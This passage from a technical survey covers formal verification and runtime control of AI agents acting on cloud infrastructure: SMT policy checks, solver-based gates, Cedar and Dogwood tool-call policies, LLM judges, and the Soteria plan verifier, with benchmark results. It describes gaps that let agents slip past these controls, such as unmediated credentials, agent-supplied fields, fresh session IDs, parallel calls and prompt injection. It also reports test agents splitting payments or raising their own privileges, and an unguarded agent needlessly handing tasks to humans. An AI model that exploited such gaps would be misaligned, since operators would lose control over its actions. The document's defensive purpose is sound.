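- f is **sufficient** if f ∧ c implies s. Every configuration that satisfies the formula then satisfies the rule, so an operator can safely enforce f. It may reject some acceptable configurations.
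- f is **necessary** if s ∧ c implies f. Anyone who knows that the rule holds can then safely rely on f. It may leave out part of what the rule guarantees.

Suppose a payment service must authenticate all requests with two independent layers of protection. It could meet this requirement with certificates from both sides and a signed token, or with certificates and an approved network address. In Acar and Goldweber's version of this example, certificates are necessary but not sufficient on their own. A customer can rely on the service to check certificates but can't assume that it checks tokens, because it might check addresses instead.

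To find such formulas, a language model first writes several candidates. An SMT solver then groups the equivalent ones and works out which imply which others, producing an entailment graph. The search for a sufficient formula starts from the strictest candidates and moves towards weaker ones. At each step from a formula u to a weaker formula v, the language model needs to judge only the configurations that v allows and u forbids, described by v ∧ ¬u. If all of them satisfy the English rule, the search moves to v. Otherwise, it keeps u.

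One AWS rule requires all methods of an API Gateway stage to have logging enabled. (A stage is a published version of an API, and its methods are the kinds of request it accepts.) Let M mean that the stage has at least one method configured, and L that every configured method has logging enabled. The strict candidate is M ∧ L, and a weaker one is M → L. The difference between them is

(M → L) ∧ ¬(M ∧ L) = ¬M,

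so the model only has to decide whether a stage with no configured methods satisfies the rule. On AWS such a stage violates the rule, so the search keeps M ∧ L. Of ten candidates that the model wrote, four had the weaker meaning and three the strict one, so a majority vote would have chosen a formula that lets violations through.

Acar and Goldweber prove that the formula the search returns is sufficient if the language model never wrongly approves a step. If it wrongly rejects one, the formula is stricter than necessary but still safe to enforce. The quality of the candidates affects only how strict the result is. A proof assistant has checked these proofs, but no proof can show that the model's judgements about English sentences are right.

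The first experiment used 64 AWS rules. For 44 of them, all the candidate formulas were equivalent, but this doesn't prove they were correct, because the same model wrote them all. For the other 20, an expert established what each rule allowed by deploying configurations that followed or broke it, and then judged the chosen formulas.

| Method of choosing a formula | Matched the expert's | Safe but stricter | Too weak | None chosen |
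|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model picks the most consistent candidate | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Language model judges each candidate separately | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The last row used the same model as the first, Claude Opus 4.6, so the improvement seems to come from asking narrower questions. But twenty cases are few, and a second experiment with 152 statements was less reassuring. A language model flagged 13 of the chosen formulas as suspect, and the researchers examined these by hand. In three cases, the model had wrongly approved a step. In the other ten, none of the candidates was sufficient. In theory, the search should then report failure, but the software treats the strictest candidates as sufficient without checking them. The researchers count these ten cases as abstentions and report that at least 98% of the results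 were safe. An operator using the software as it stood would have received a formula that was too weak in all 13 cases, about 9% of the total. There may have been others, since nobody examined the formulas that weren't flagged.

These rules describe how resources should be configured, so they are end-state rules. Even a perfect translation of all of them would allow Terraform to empty the booking database, and the rule that databases must be encrypted prompted the agent's edit. Rules about what a plan may delete, or how many servers it may replace at once, depend on the operator's systems, so the operator has to write them.

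### Proving what an access policy allows

An access policy lists which accounts may perform which operations on which resources. Analyzing these policies with SMT solvers is probably the most widely deployed formal check on cloud configurations. AWS engineers described their tool for this, Zelkova, in 2018. Neha Rungta of AWS wrote in 2022 that its use had grown from a thousand solver calls a day to a billion within five years.

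In AWS's policy language, a request succeeds if at least one "allow" statement matches it and no "deny" statement does. Suppose an agent has to write backups to a storage bucket but must not be able to delete any. Its policy allows every storage operation, written `s3:*`, on the files in the bucket, and denies `s3:DeleteObject`. For a request r to that bucket, the policy becomes the formula

allowed(r) = (r.action starts with "s3:") ∧ (r.action ≠ "s3:DeleteObject").

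To check the invariant, the tool uses the solver to search for an allowed request whose action is one of AWS's operations for deleting files. The solver returns `s3:DeleteObjectVersion`, a separate operation that permanently deletes one version of a file. The agent's owner can then deny that operation too and run the check again. If the solver proves that no such request exists, the proof covers every possible request, but it rules out only deletions. The corrected policy still lets the agent overwrite a backup with an empty file.

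Access policies suit this method unusually well. The policy language is small and has no loops, so the translation into logic can be exact. AWS defines what policies mean and evaluates them on every request, whether it comes from Terraform, an agent's script or a person. This gives the check something close to complete mediation, which a check on Terraform plans lacks if the agent also holds a credential for the cloud API. AWS also provides ready-made checks for common questions, such as whether a policy lets anyone on the internet read a bucket, so customers can use the tool without writing a specification.

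Language models need this help because they are weak at writing access policies. In Jouini's tests, tasks on IAM, AWS's system for managing access, had the lowest pass rate of any large group. GPT-4o passed 56% of them with documentation and retries, and 72% when it could also read the OPA rules.

A policy like the corrected one could have protected PocketOS's database. But an access policy can't express the two-server rule, because it decides each request using only that request's attributes, which don't include the number of servers already out of traffic.

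## Checking each action against formal rules before it runs

To enforce the two-server rule, a checker needs a record of which servers are already out of traffic when an agent asks to drain another. A gate, which is a runtime monitor between the agent and the system, can keep this record. The agent proposes an action in a fixed format, such as `drain` with the parameter `b`. A deterministic program then either applies a rule to the request or works out the state the action would produce. The gate passes on acceptable actions and blocks the rest.

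Oracle described such a gate in 2026 as a "conceptual reference architecture", so its description is not evidence that the design works. In Oracle's example, a user asks an agent to clean up unused servers, and the agent proposes to delete several idle ones. A program turns each proposed deletion into structured facts, such as the type of action, the environment and the approval status. If a server belongs to production and nobody has approved its deletion, a decision engine returns "deny" and the rule that applied. Oracle notes that the check depends on accurate facts and does not prove the language model or the whole system correct.

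### The proof by induction

Let δ(s, a) be the state that the model predicts will result from running action a in state s. The gate approves a only if δ(s, a) satisfies the invariant I. If the first state satisfies I, every later state does too.

The proof is by induction on the agent's actions. The operator checks s₀ before the agent starts, so I(s₀) holds. Now suppose that I(sᵢ) holds and the agent proposes an action a. If the gate blocks a, then sᵢ₊₁ = sᵢ, so the invariant still holds. If the gate approves a, then sᵢ₊₁ = δ(sᵢ, a), which the gate has already found to satisfy I. The invariant therefore holds after every action.

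These are Lamport's two obligations, but the gate makes the second much easier to meet. The gate blocks any step that would break the invariant, and it checks only the system's current state, so nobody has to find a stronger invariant to rule out unreachable states.

In the plan that upgraded two servers at once, the gate approves draining A, which leaves two servers serving traffic, and blocks draining B, which would leave one. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions, so it also holds for a confused or hostile agent. The next section covers whether the agent can finish the upgrade or gets stuck halfway.

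### An SMT solver as the gate

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, built a gate of this kind around the SMT solver Z3. In their main example, an agent can transfer money but must stay within a daily limit. The state consists of the total paid out so far (o), the limit (ℓ) and the agent's privilege level (p), which start at 0, 500 and 1. There are two invariants:

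o ≤ ℓ

if ℓ ≠ 500, then p ≥ 10.

The second one stops an agent with low privileges from raising its own limit.

The agent must write each action as a data record containing only the action's name and parameters. The gate rejects any record with an unknown action or an extra field, so the agent can't add a claim that the finance director has approved a payment. A fixed program then translates the record into logic, and the solver checks whether the current state, the action and the invariants can all be true together. If they can, the action runs.

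Suppose the agent wants to pay out 600 and splits the amount into transfers of 350 and 250. The first transfer passes. For the second, leaving out the privilege level, the formula is

(o = 350) ∧ (ℓ = 500) ∧ (o′ = o + 250) ∧ (ℓ′ = ℓ) ∧ (o′ ≤ ℓ′),

where the primes mark values after the transfer. The formula requires 600 ≤ 500, so the solver finds it unsatisfiable and the gate blocks the transfer. The solver also returns an unsat core, a set of conditions that contradict one another. Here it contains the starting values, both transfers, the quota and the conditions that keep the limit unchanged. An agent or engineer can use it much like a counterexample.

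Wu and colleagues' solver looks for an acceptable next state, whereas the usual query describes a *violation* and the solver must show that none exists. The two queries agree if the action's description determines the next state completely. If it doesn't, the first can approve an unsafe action and the second can block a safe one. Suppose A is out of traffic and the agent proposes to drain B. If the description of `drain` omits that the other servers stay as they are, the solver may find an acceptable next state in which A is back in traffic and approve the action. A gate that searched for a violation would find one and block the action. The conditions on the limit in the formula above are the frame conditions that prevent this mistake, and a designer who might forget some would do better to search for violations.

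Wu and colleagues' theorem applies the induction above to this gate. It assumes that every action passes through the gate, that the agent can't change the rules or the recorded state, and that each action works exactly as described.

They tested the gate on 90 tasks. In 30, the agent had to get past the limit by splitting payments, and in another 30, by changing the rules or its own privileges. The last 30 were legitimate payments. They compared the gate with access rules that looked at each request separately and with a language model that judged whether to allow an action.

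| Agent's model | Attacks stopped by access rules | by a language model | by the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 50.0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 53.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 98.3% | 75.0% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.0% | 43.3% | 100% |

A sixth model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced no valid runs. The solver blocked no legitimate payments. It took 0.44 milliseconds on average and under 2.3 milliseconds in 99% of cases, while the judge took about 15 seconds on average. The comparison favours the solver because its time covers only solving, while the judge's includes writing out an answer. Even so, a few milliseconds add little to the time an agent takes to choose its next action.

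Wu and colleagues define an attack as a violation of the same rules that the solver enforces, so the perfect score suggests only that their program implements those rules correctly. It doesn't show that anyone could write adequate rules for a real company's systems. They themselves describe the experiments as illustrations, not as a representative benchmark.

A second test covered a rule that depended on earlier events. An agent running on Kimi K2.5 had to copy confidential data from an internal network to the internet. It could read the data only while connected to the internal network, and reading it set a permanent mark on the session. The gate never let a marked session switch to the internet. The agent read the data in the sixth round, then kept trying to reach the internet until it gave up after the twelfth. Because the mark recorded that the data had been read, the gate could enforce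 the rule by checking each state on its own, without the session's history.

### Assumptions about the running system

The induction is valid only if every change passes through the gate (complete mediation), because it assumes that the next state is either the old one or the one the gate predicted. If an engineer drains C by hand just after the gate approves draining A, the next state is neither of these.

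The gate must also handle proposals one at a time, or two agents could each drain a server at the same time. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes a design in which agents can only propose changes. A single program sees the whole state, decides on each proposal in turn and logs every decision. In Sterling's example, the program stops two agents from overspending a shared budget of $100,000 when one tries to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000.

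Mediation is hardest when an agent has a command line, because a script's text may not show what it will do. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes one solution, Rex, which runs scripts in a language with no built-in access to the machine. A script can read a file or restart a service only through operations that Rex provides, and Rex checks each operation against a policy when the script calls it. Rex controls only the scripts it runs, so the operator still has to take away the agent's ordinary command line.

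An action may not do what its description says, even if every change passes through the gate. Suppose the description of `restore` says that the server serves traffic again. The agent restores A after its upgrade, but the new version fails to start. The gate now records three servers in traffic and approves draining B, which leaves only C serving traffic. To prevent this, the gate could update its record from a health check on A instead of from the predicted effect. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the model and the real system may differ more as agents gain access to more kinds of action.

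### When a server crashes

A crash can break the invariant even if every action passes through the gate and does what its description says. For example, if B crashes after the gate has correctly approved the guarded `drain` of A, only C is left.

The theorem doesn't cover crashes. In their appendix, Wu and colleagues define the system's transitions as those that satisfy the solver's constraints, so it is almost true by definition that no transition breaks a rule. A crash is not a transition in this sense, because nobody proposes it and the solver never checks it.

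Reading the live state before each decision helps only if the crash has already happened. If server B crashes while all three servers are in traffic, a gate that relies on its own record still counts three and approves draining server A, while a gate that checks the servers counts two and blocks the action. Neither gate can protect against a crash that happens after A has left traffic.

To cover crashes, the operator has to state how many the system must tolerate. With n servers, of which d are drained and c have crashed, at least n − d − c are serving. An upgrade needs d = 1 at some point. If one crash must be tolerated at any time, c can also be 1, so the two-server rule requires

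n − 1 − 1 ≥ 2, and therefore n ≥ 4.

| Servers | In traffic at the start | After one drain | After one drain and one crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | **1** |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

No upgrade of three servers is safe, because every plan has to drain at least one. A correct gate would block the first step of all 1,680 plans, including the six that were safe without crashes. With four servers, the gate can enforce a limit of one drained server at a time. The invariant then follows from the gate's guarantee that d ≤ 1 and the operator's assumption that c ≤ 1.

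The gate can't enforce the operator's assumption, and an upgrade is a bad time to rely on it. If the new version has a fault that appears only under heavy traffic, all the servers running it may crash together. Waiting after each upgrade before starting the next would make this less likely, but no proof about the order of actions can rule it out.

Hublet, Basin and Krstić study this limit in general in *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*. The rules an enforcer can guarantee depend on which events it can suppress and which it can cause. A gate can suppress a drain but not a crash. An enforcer that can also start actions could return A to traffic when B crashes. With three servers, it could then guarantee that the site never has fewer than two for longer than a minute, provided that A always restarts in time and nothing else crashes. It could not guarantee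 that the site always has at least two.

### Cedar policies on an agent's tool calls

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announces a policy check that operators can use in production with AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents. The service's gateway receives an agent's tool calls and evaluates each one against the operator's policies before allowing or denying it. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the check sits outside the language model because AWS treats the model as untrusted, since it can misread its task or follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. The check covers only calls that go through the gateway, so the operator must make sure that every call does.

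Operators write the policies in Cedar, an open-source language for access rules. A policy for deleting disks could look like this:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"DeleteVolume",
  resource
)
when { context.input.environment == "staging" };
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, and `context.input` contains the parameters of the tool call. As with AWS's access policies, a request is allowed only if a `permit` policy matches it and no `forbid` policy does. When an agent asks which tools exist, the gateway leaves out those that the policies would always deny.

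This example has a serious flaw, because the agent itself fills in the `environment` field. An agent that mistakes a production disk for a staging disk will write "staging", and the gateway will allow the deletion. AWS points out that the model supplies a call's parameters, while some facts, such as a customer's tier, come from a signed login token that the model can't alter. For the policy to protect production, a trusted program has to look up the disk's environment and add it to the request.

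AWS has verified parts of the software that evaluates policies. According to AWS's *Introducing Cedar, an open-source language for access control* (2023), its engineers modelled this software formally, proved properties of the model, and relied on testing to check that the actual program, written in Rust, behaves like the model.

A separate tool, Cedar Analysis, translates the policies themselves into formulas, much as the SMT tools for cloud access policies do. It can prove several things about them:

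- A policy never permits anything, for example because it requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum".
- A policy permits every use of a tool, for example because it accepts orders of at least 100 items and also orders of fewer than 100.
- One policy cancels another. If one permits refunds below $100 to Gold customers and another forbids them refunds below $500, they get no refunds below $100 at all.
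- An edited policy permits more than the old version did. In AWS's example, an extra condition on an exception looks like a restriction, but it allows a bulk discount on 73 limited-edition items that the old policy refused.

However, an operator can bypass the analysis. AWS documents one validation mode that rejects a new policy if the analysis finds a problem, and another that ignores the findings.

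The analysis can't show whether a policy matches its author's intention. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* contains an accidental example. The stated requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the policy allows only amounts *below* 500, so it refuses a refund of exactly $500. The policy is neither contradictory nor too broad, so the checks for those faults don't flag it. This mistake only blocks a refund that should be allowed, but the checks would also miss the opposite mistake, which would allow a refund that should be blocked.

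### Rules that depend on earlier calls

Like a cloud access policy, a Cedar policy is evaluated against only the current request, so it can't express the two-server rule in terms of the calls alone. A policy that allows any upgrade must permit draining A, B and C, so it permits all 1,680 plans. An operator can enforce the rule by having a trusted program add the current number of serving servers to each request, but the check is then reliable only if that count is accurate.

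In 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that lets rules refer to earlier calls. AWS's *Temporal policies* includes a rule that permits an agent to sell shares only if someone approved a sale of the same stock and the same number of shares within the past hour. Other rules can limit how often an action happens or keep a running total below a threshold. Dogwood could therefore limit an agent to draining one server an hour.

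That rule still differs from the two-server rule. If A's upgrade takes 70 minutes, the agent may drain B while A is out. The history contains only tool calls and their outcomes, so it doesn't show crashes. The count also applies to a single session, and the caller chooses the session's identifier. Two agents in separate sessions can therefore each drain a server, and one agent can drain a second server by starting a new session. AWS warns about this in its documentation. The software that starts the agent should set the identifier, and the agent should not be able to change it.

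InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes another problem, which parallel calls cause. If an agent may transfer at most $5,000 in total and sends three requests for $2,000 each at once, a rule that adds up completed transfers lets all three pass, because the total is still zero when each request arrives. If the rule adds up requested transfers, the third request brings the total to $6,000 and the gateway denies it. The two versions of the rule differ by one word. Similarly, a rule that counts completed drains would let an agent take all three servers out of traffic by sending the drain requests at once.

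InfoQ reports that Cedar's automated analysis doesn't work on Dogwood's temporal conditions, which can refer to earlier calls, and that AWS made Dogwood a separate language for this reason. Operators can therefore get proofs of what a rule permits only if the rule is about single calls rather than sequences. For the three servers, a small state model that includes which servers are drained is probably better, since a model checker can examine all 64 states and the gate needs to evaluate only one simple condition.

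### A language model as the judge

Many agent systems ask a second language model to judge whether an action is acceptable. Sterling criticises this practice because nothing happens if the judge's recommendation is wrong. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the judge stopped between 43% and 100% of the attacks, depending on the model. It sometimes misread the rules or reached a conclusion that didn't match its reasoning. It also wrongly blocked 6.7% of the legitimate payments in the runs with GPT-5.4. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes with a simple spending limit, but a high score on past cases doesn't guarantee a correct decision on the next one, especially if an attacker can choose the wording.

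A judge can, however, object to something that no rule covers. It might have noticed that PocketOS's agent was about to delete a disk during a task that didn't call for deletions. A formal gate without a rule on disks would have allowed the request. Wu and colleagues concede that their solver proves only that the stated rules aren't violated, and that an agent can exploit the gap left by any rule the designers forgot.

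| | Formal gate | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that break a stated rule | blocks all of them, if the assumptions hold | blocks some |
| Harm that no rule mentions | allows it | may notice it |
| Same request in the same state | same answer | answer may vary |
| Requests in ordinary language | needs a translation first | can read them directly |

An operator can use both the gate and the judge without weakening the proof, as long as the judge can only block actions. A blocked action leaves the state unchanged, so the induction still works however unreliable the judge is. If the judge can overrule the gate's refusals, the guarantee no longer holds. AgentCore supports a judge that can only block. In an AWS example, a `forbid` policy applies when a content filter's confidence that a text is violent exceeds a threshold. Because `forbid` overrides `permit`, a wrong score can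 block a harmless action but can't allow one that the other policies deny.

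## Proving a whole agent plan before the first action: Soteria

A gate decides on one action at a time, so it can't tell whether the agent will be able to finish what it has started. In *Guardians of the Agents* (2025), Erik Meijer proposes that an agent instead write its whole workflow as a small program, which a verifier checks before any of it runs. The Java platform similarly checks compiled programs for certain errors before running them.

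Meijer's main concern is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that an agent reads. For example, an agent that summarises someone's emails may read one that contains an instruction to forward the summary to an outsider. If the agent has to write its workflow before it reads any emails, the emails can't add steps to it. A runtime monitor could also block the forwarding, but by then the agent would already have read the private messages. Infrastructure agents run the same risk when they read log files, which often contain text that outsiders sent to the system.

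### Deleting two files

Meijer gives a small example of a faulty specification. A user asks an agent to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`. The agent's `delete_file` tool accepts patterns, so the model writes a workflow with the single call `delete_file("*.txt")`, which is shorter than two separate calls.

Let F be the set of files before the workflow runs and F′ the set afterwards. The tool's postcondition is that no file matching the pattern remains in F′. The task's postcondition is

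foo.txt ∉ F′ ∧ bar.txt ∉ F′.

The one-call workflow satisfies this, so the verifier approves it, and the user loses every other text file in the folder.

Meijer's remedy is a frame condition on the tool, which requires files that don't match the pattern to stay as they were. He writes that the `*.txt` workflow then fails verification. That actually takes another frame condition, on the task itself, which his printed conditions leave out:

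for every file f other than foo.txt and bar.txt, f ∈ F′ if and only if f ∈ F.

Without it, nothing in the task forbids deleting `notes.txt`. With it, the verifier rejects the pattern even if the folder contains only the two unwanted files, because the proof has to hold for every possible folder.

The tool's frame condition is still necessary, because without it the verifier would reject the correct workflow too. In this style of proof, anything a postcondition doesn't mention may have changed, so deleting `foo.txt` might also have deleted `notes.txt`. PDDL assumes that anything an action's effects don't mention stays the same, so a forgotten effect there lets bad plans through rather than causing good ones to be rejected.

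Meijer's workflows are simple sequences of steps, but an agent that changes infrastructure also needs plans that depend on what it finds, such as whether a disk has a backup. Meijer also notes that nobody had formally measured how writing workflows in advance affects an agent's performance.

### Plans with branches

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at Princeton University and the data company Snowflake that verifies such plans. The language model writes its plan as a guarded transition system, a set of named states, each with one or more branches. A branch has a guard (a condition on the values known so far), at most one tool call, and the name of the next state. The plan ends in an accepting state if it has completed the task, or in a halting state if it has stopped in an orderly way without completing it.

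Every tool has a contract with a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its inputs and result. Unlike a PDDL action, a contract doesn't describe how the outside system changes, so the rules refer to the history of calls, which records the tools the agent called, their order, and their inputs and results. In He and colleagues' main example, an airline's agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger hasn't flown any part of it.

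A backup rule for infrastructure can take the same form. Suppose that `check_backup` returns true if a recent, restorable copy of a volume exists outside that volume. Every deletion must follow a successful check of the same volume:

∀ d: delete_volume. ∃ c: check_backup. c ≺ d ∧ c.volume = d.volume ∧ c.result = true

Here c ≺ d means that call c came before call d. Now suppose an agent has to retire a volume and proposes this plan, in a slightly simplified version of Soteria's notation:

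```
def retire(vol):
    def lookup():
        info = call(get_volume, vol)
        goto(choose)
    def choose():
        if info.environment == 'staging':
            goto(delete)
        else:
            goto(check)
    def check():
        ok = call(check_backup, vol)
        goto(delete)
    def delete():
        call(delete_volume, vol)
        goto(done)
    accepting(done)
```

The calls' return values are unknown before the plan runs, so Soteria follows each path with a symbolic state, in which formulas describe the possible values of the variables. On one path `info.environment` equals "staging", and on the other it has any other value. Soteria also keeps what it calls a ghost state, which exists only in the proof and contains a step counter, a log of calls for each tool that the rules mention, and a record of which tools' results went into each variable.

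| Path | Backup checks in the log | Deletions in the log | Backup rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| lookup, choose, delete | none | `vol` at step 1 | **fails**, because there was no check |
| lookup, choose, check, delete | `vol` at step 1, result unknown | `vol` at step 2 | **fails**, because the result may be false |

PocketOS's agent guessed that its deletion would affect only staging, a shortcut much like the first path. The mistake on the other path is easier to overlook because the plan checks for a backup but deletes the volume whether or not it finds one.

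The record of where values came from lets operators write rules about data flow. For example, an operator could require every deletion to use an identifier returned by a lookup, so that the agent can't make one up.

### Three checks and a repair

Soteria translates the plan into Dafny, a programming language whose verifier turns claims about a program into formulas for the SMT solver Z3. It checks three things:

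- **Contracts.** Every call must satisfy the tool's precondition whenever the plan reaches it.
- **Progress.** The plan must not get stuck in an unfinished state where no branch applies. If `choose` had branches only for "staging" and "production", a volume labelled "test" would stop the plan there.
- **Policy compliance.** Every rule must hold in every accepting or halting state, on every path that leads there.

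Soteria checks the policy only where the plan ends, but unlike the end-state checks discussed so far, it uses a log of every call. A deletion without an earlier backup check therefore still breaks the rule, even if a backup check follows.

When a check fails, Soteria returns the error to the language model, which revises the plan. In the main experiments the model could retry up to eight times. Here the repair is to check every volume and use the result:

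```
def retire(vol):
    def check():
        ok = call(check_backup, vol)
        goto(decide)
    def decide():
        if ok:
            goto(delete)
        else:
            goto(no_backup)
    def delete():
        call(delete_volume, vol)
        goto(done)
    accepting(done)
    halting(no_backup)
```

The only path to a deletion now goes through `ok`, so the solver can derive that the check returned true. The path to `no_backup` contains no deletion, so it satisfies the rule trivially.

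A plan that satisfies the backup rule can still destroy everything. Suppose volume v holds the only backup of w, and w holds the only backup of v. An agent checks both volumes, both checks succeed, and the agent deletes both. Each deletion followed a successful check of the same volume, but all the data is gone. To prevent this, the rule needs another condition, that no other deletion comes between the check and the deletion:

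¬∃ x: delete_volume. c ≺ x ∧ x ≺ d

The agent then has to delete v before it checks w. That check returns false, and the plan halts with w intact.

### Sub-plans

Long plans are harder to write and to verify, so Soteria keeps a library of smaller plans that it has already verified. A parent plan can call one of these, such as `retire`, as a sub-plan. The verifier proves that the sub-plan's precondition holds at that point and then relies on its postcondition without examining its steps. If a rule spans several sub-plans, their preconditions and postconditions have to include whatever the parent plan's proof needs. For instance, a sub-plan that upgrades one server should guarantee that the server is receiving traffic again when the sub-plan ends.

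He and colleagues tested sub-plans with GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks. The median plan shrank from 11 states to 8. Soteria verified 65 of 68 plans with sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 without them, and the share that passed on the first attempt rose from 23.3% to 48.5%. Without sub-plans, the model often broke the same rule again after several retries, because fixing the violation required a different plan. Most of the errors that remained with sub-plans were syntax errors, which are easier to correct.

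If no plan passes within the allowed retries, Soteria can go ahead with a partly verified plan. It then warns the agent about each rule it couldn't prove and relies on a runtime monitor to enforce those rules.

### Following the plan

In Soteria's guided mode, the agent sees the plan as a flow chart that gets simpler as the work proceeds, but it may call other tools. Before each call runs, a monitor checks the tool's precondition, adds the proposed call to the history, and tests whether the call would break any rule. The monitor needs no solver because it only has to search a list of past calls. If it blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and the remaining steps of the plan.

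After each call, the monitor compares the result with the tool's postcondition. A mismatch means the contract is wrong and the proof can't be trusted, so Soteria aborts the task. By then the call has taken effect, and a deletion may be impossible to undo.

In strict mode, the agent may make only the calls that the plan allows in its current state, and Soteria accepts only fully verified plans. Suppose a customer asks an agent to cancel one reservation and look up another. If the plan doesn't include the lookup, strict mode blocks it, while guided mode allows it because the lookup breaks no rule. Strict mode seems better for production databases, where an unplanned call is more likely to be a mistake than to be useful.

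However, a strict plan needs a branch for every problem the agent might have to handle. When a call fails because of a network timeout, the agent stays in the same state and tries again. Plans can't contain loops, so the agent can't check a server's health every ten seconds until it responds, unless a single tool does the waiting. A separate construct lets a plan apply the same action to each item in a list.

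Some rules require a later action, such as returning every drained server to traffic. A monitor can't enforce such a rule by blocking calls, because the agent breaks it by not making a call. Soteria's monitor checks for unmet obligations when the task ends, and the plan check can reject a plan that would leave an obligation unmet.

### Safe steps into a dead end

A dead end is a state that satisfies every invariant but from which no permitted sequence of actions reaches the goal. The induction argument for the gate shows that the system never enters an unsafe state, but not that it avoids dead ends.

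Under the two-server rule alone, the three-server upgrade has no dead ends, because the agent can reach the goal from all 32 safe states. For example, if a gate blocks the agent from draining B while A is out, the agent can upgrade A, restore it and continue. Adding the ban on mixed versions leaves 14 permitted states, and the agent can reach the goal from only seven of them. The current state, with three old servers in traffic, isn't one of the seven, which is why the monitor in the earlier example got stuck.

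No safe plan existed in that case, but a gate can also let an agent take a step that rules out an existing safe plan. Suppose an agent has to delete a volume that has no backup, and must also hand back a temporary permission to create backups. If it makes the backup first, it can finish the task. If it hands back the permission first, which no rule forbids, it can no longer make the backup that the deletion requires. Each step looks fine on its own, so only a check of the whole plan would reveal that the order is wrong.

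*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), the study of customer-service agents mentioned earlier, found that blocking most unsafe actions rarely led agents to complete tasks safely. It covered 2,970 episodes with two small open models. In episodes where a verifier blocked at least one action, the larger model went on to complete 21% of the simpler tasks and almost none of the complex retail tasks. The two architectures with a verifier used 2 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as an agent without one.

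These figures probably exaggerate the problem. The same small model acted as planner, agent and verifier, so the verifier was unreliable. After three rejected attempts, the system accepted the last proposal anyway. The tasks in which the verifier intervened may also have been harder already. Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest certainty rating, as they do for seven of the nine main claims they assess in the field.

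They suggest that models rarely see refusals in training, so each block puts the agent in an unfamiliar situation where it makes further mistakes. Nobody has tested this, but it would explain why Agent-C, which steers the model towards a permitted call, did better. Agent-C raised GPT-5's task completion rate from 66.1% to 70.6% and its compliance with the rules to 100%.

Soteria applies the same idea to whole plans by showing a blocked agent a pre-checked route. The protection is incomplete in guided mode, because the agent can leave the route through a series of permitted calls and reach a state the plan doesn't cover, where it has to rely on its own reasoning. The progress check also accepts a plan that drains server A and then halts because of a problem, even though this leaves A out of traffic. With the rule that every drained server must return, the verifier would reject this plan, because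 rules also apply in halting states.

### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested Soteria on three benchmarks, none of which involves infrastructure. The agent managed airline reservations in 50 tasks and retail orders in 114. The other 43 tasks, from the Toolathlon benchmark, involved files, documents and a command line. Each of four language models attempted every task once.

The researchers compared Soteria with an agent that had only the written policy and with three kinds of runtime check. NeMo Guardrails has a language model judge each call, AgentSpec applies formal rules to each call, and Agent Behavioral Contracts checks preconditions and invariants. The table gives the percentage of tasks the agent completed without breaking a rule, first for the best of the four alternatives and then for Soteria.

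| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 → 60.0 | 20.2 → 35.1 | 2.3 → 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 → 62.0 | 38.6 → 45.6 | 2.3 → 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 → 70.0 | 31.6 → 56.1 | 4.7 → 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 → 88.0 | 46.5 → 90.4 | 11.6 → 18.6 |

The improvements range from 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points. With Soteria, no task in any of the twelve combinations broke a rule. The best result among the alternatives was 93% of tasks without a violation.

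As with Wu and colleagues' solver, the perfect score is expected, because the monitor enforced the same rules used for scoring. The completion rates are more informative. On the airline and retail tasks, every model completed more tasks with Soteria than without any guardrail, even if the unguarded agent's violations are ignored. This is partly because a plan made the agents less hesitant. When a retail task required a change to an order, Claude Opus 4.6 without guardrails made the change in only 57% of cases and passed 23 tasks to a human, including one where it had already made eleven calls and found everything it needed. With a plan, it always made the change.

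On Toolathlon, the benchmark closest to an infrastructure agent's work, Opus completed 13 of the 43 tasks without guardrails and eight with Soteria. It broke rules in eight of the 13 tasks it completed without guardrails. Most violations on this benchmark were skipped precautions, such as not reading a file back after writing it, so breaking a rule didn't necessarily cause any damage.

The gains are also less certain than they appear in the table. In five repeated runs on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria was limited to three planning retries in these runs to save time and money. The comparison leaves out Agent-C, although Dantas and colleagues report full compliance for it in the same two domains, retail and airline.

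### What the proof contributed

He and colleagues also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks. Each cell shows the percentage of tasks completed without a violation, then the percentage of all tasks without a violation.

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 44 / 74 | 32 / 54 |
| With verification | 46 / 80 | 32 / 56 |
| With sub-plans as well | 50 / 80 | 38 / 58 |
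| With the runtime monitor as well | 60 / 100 | 62 / 100 |

Verifying the plans made little difference without the monitor. In guided mode, a correct plan is only advice, and the agents often departed from it. Even with verified plans and sub-plans, Gemini broke a rule in 42% of the tasks. The 100% figure therefore depends on the monitor. The proof could replace the monitor only in strict mode, for which He and colleagues report no results.

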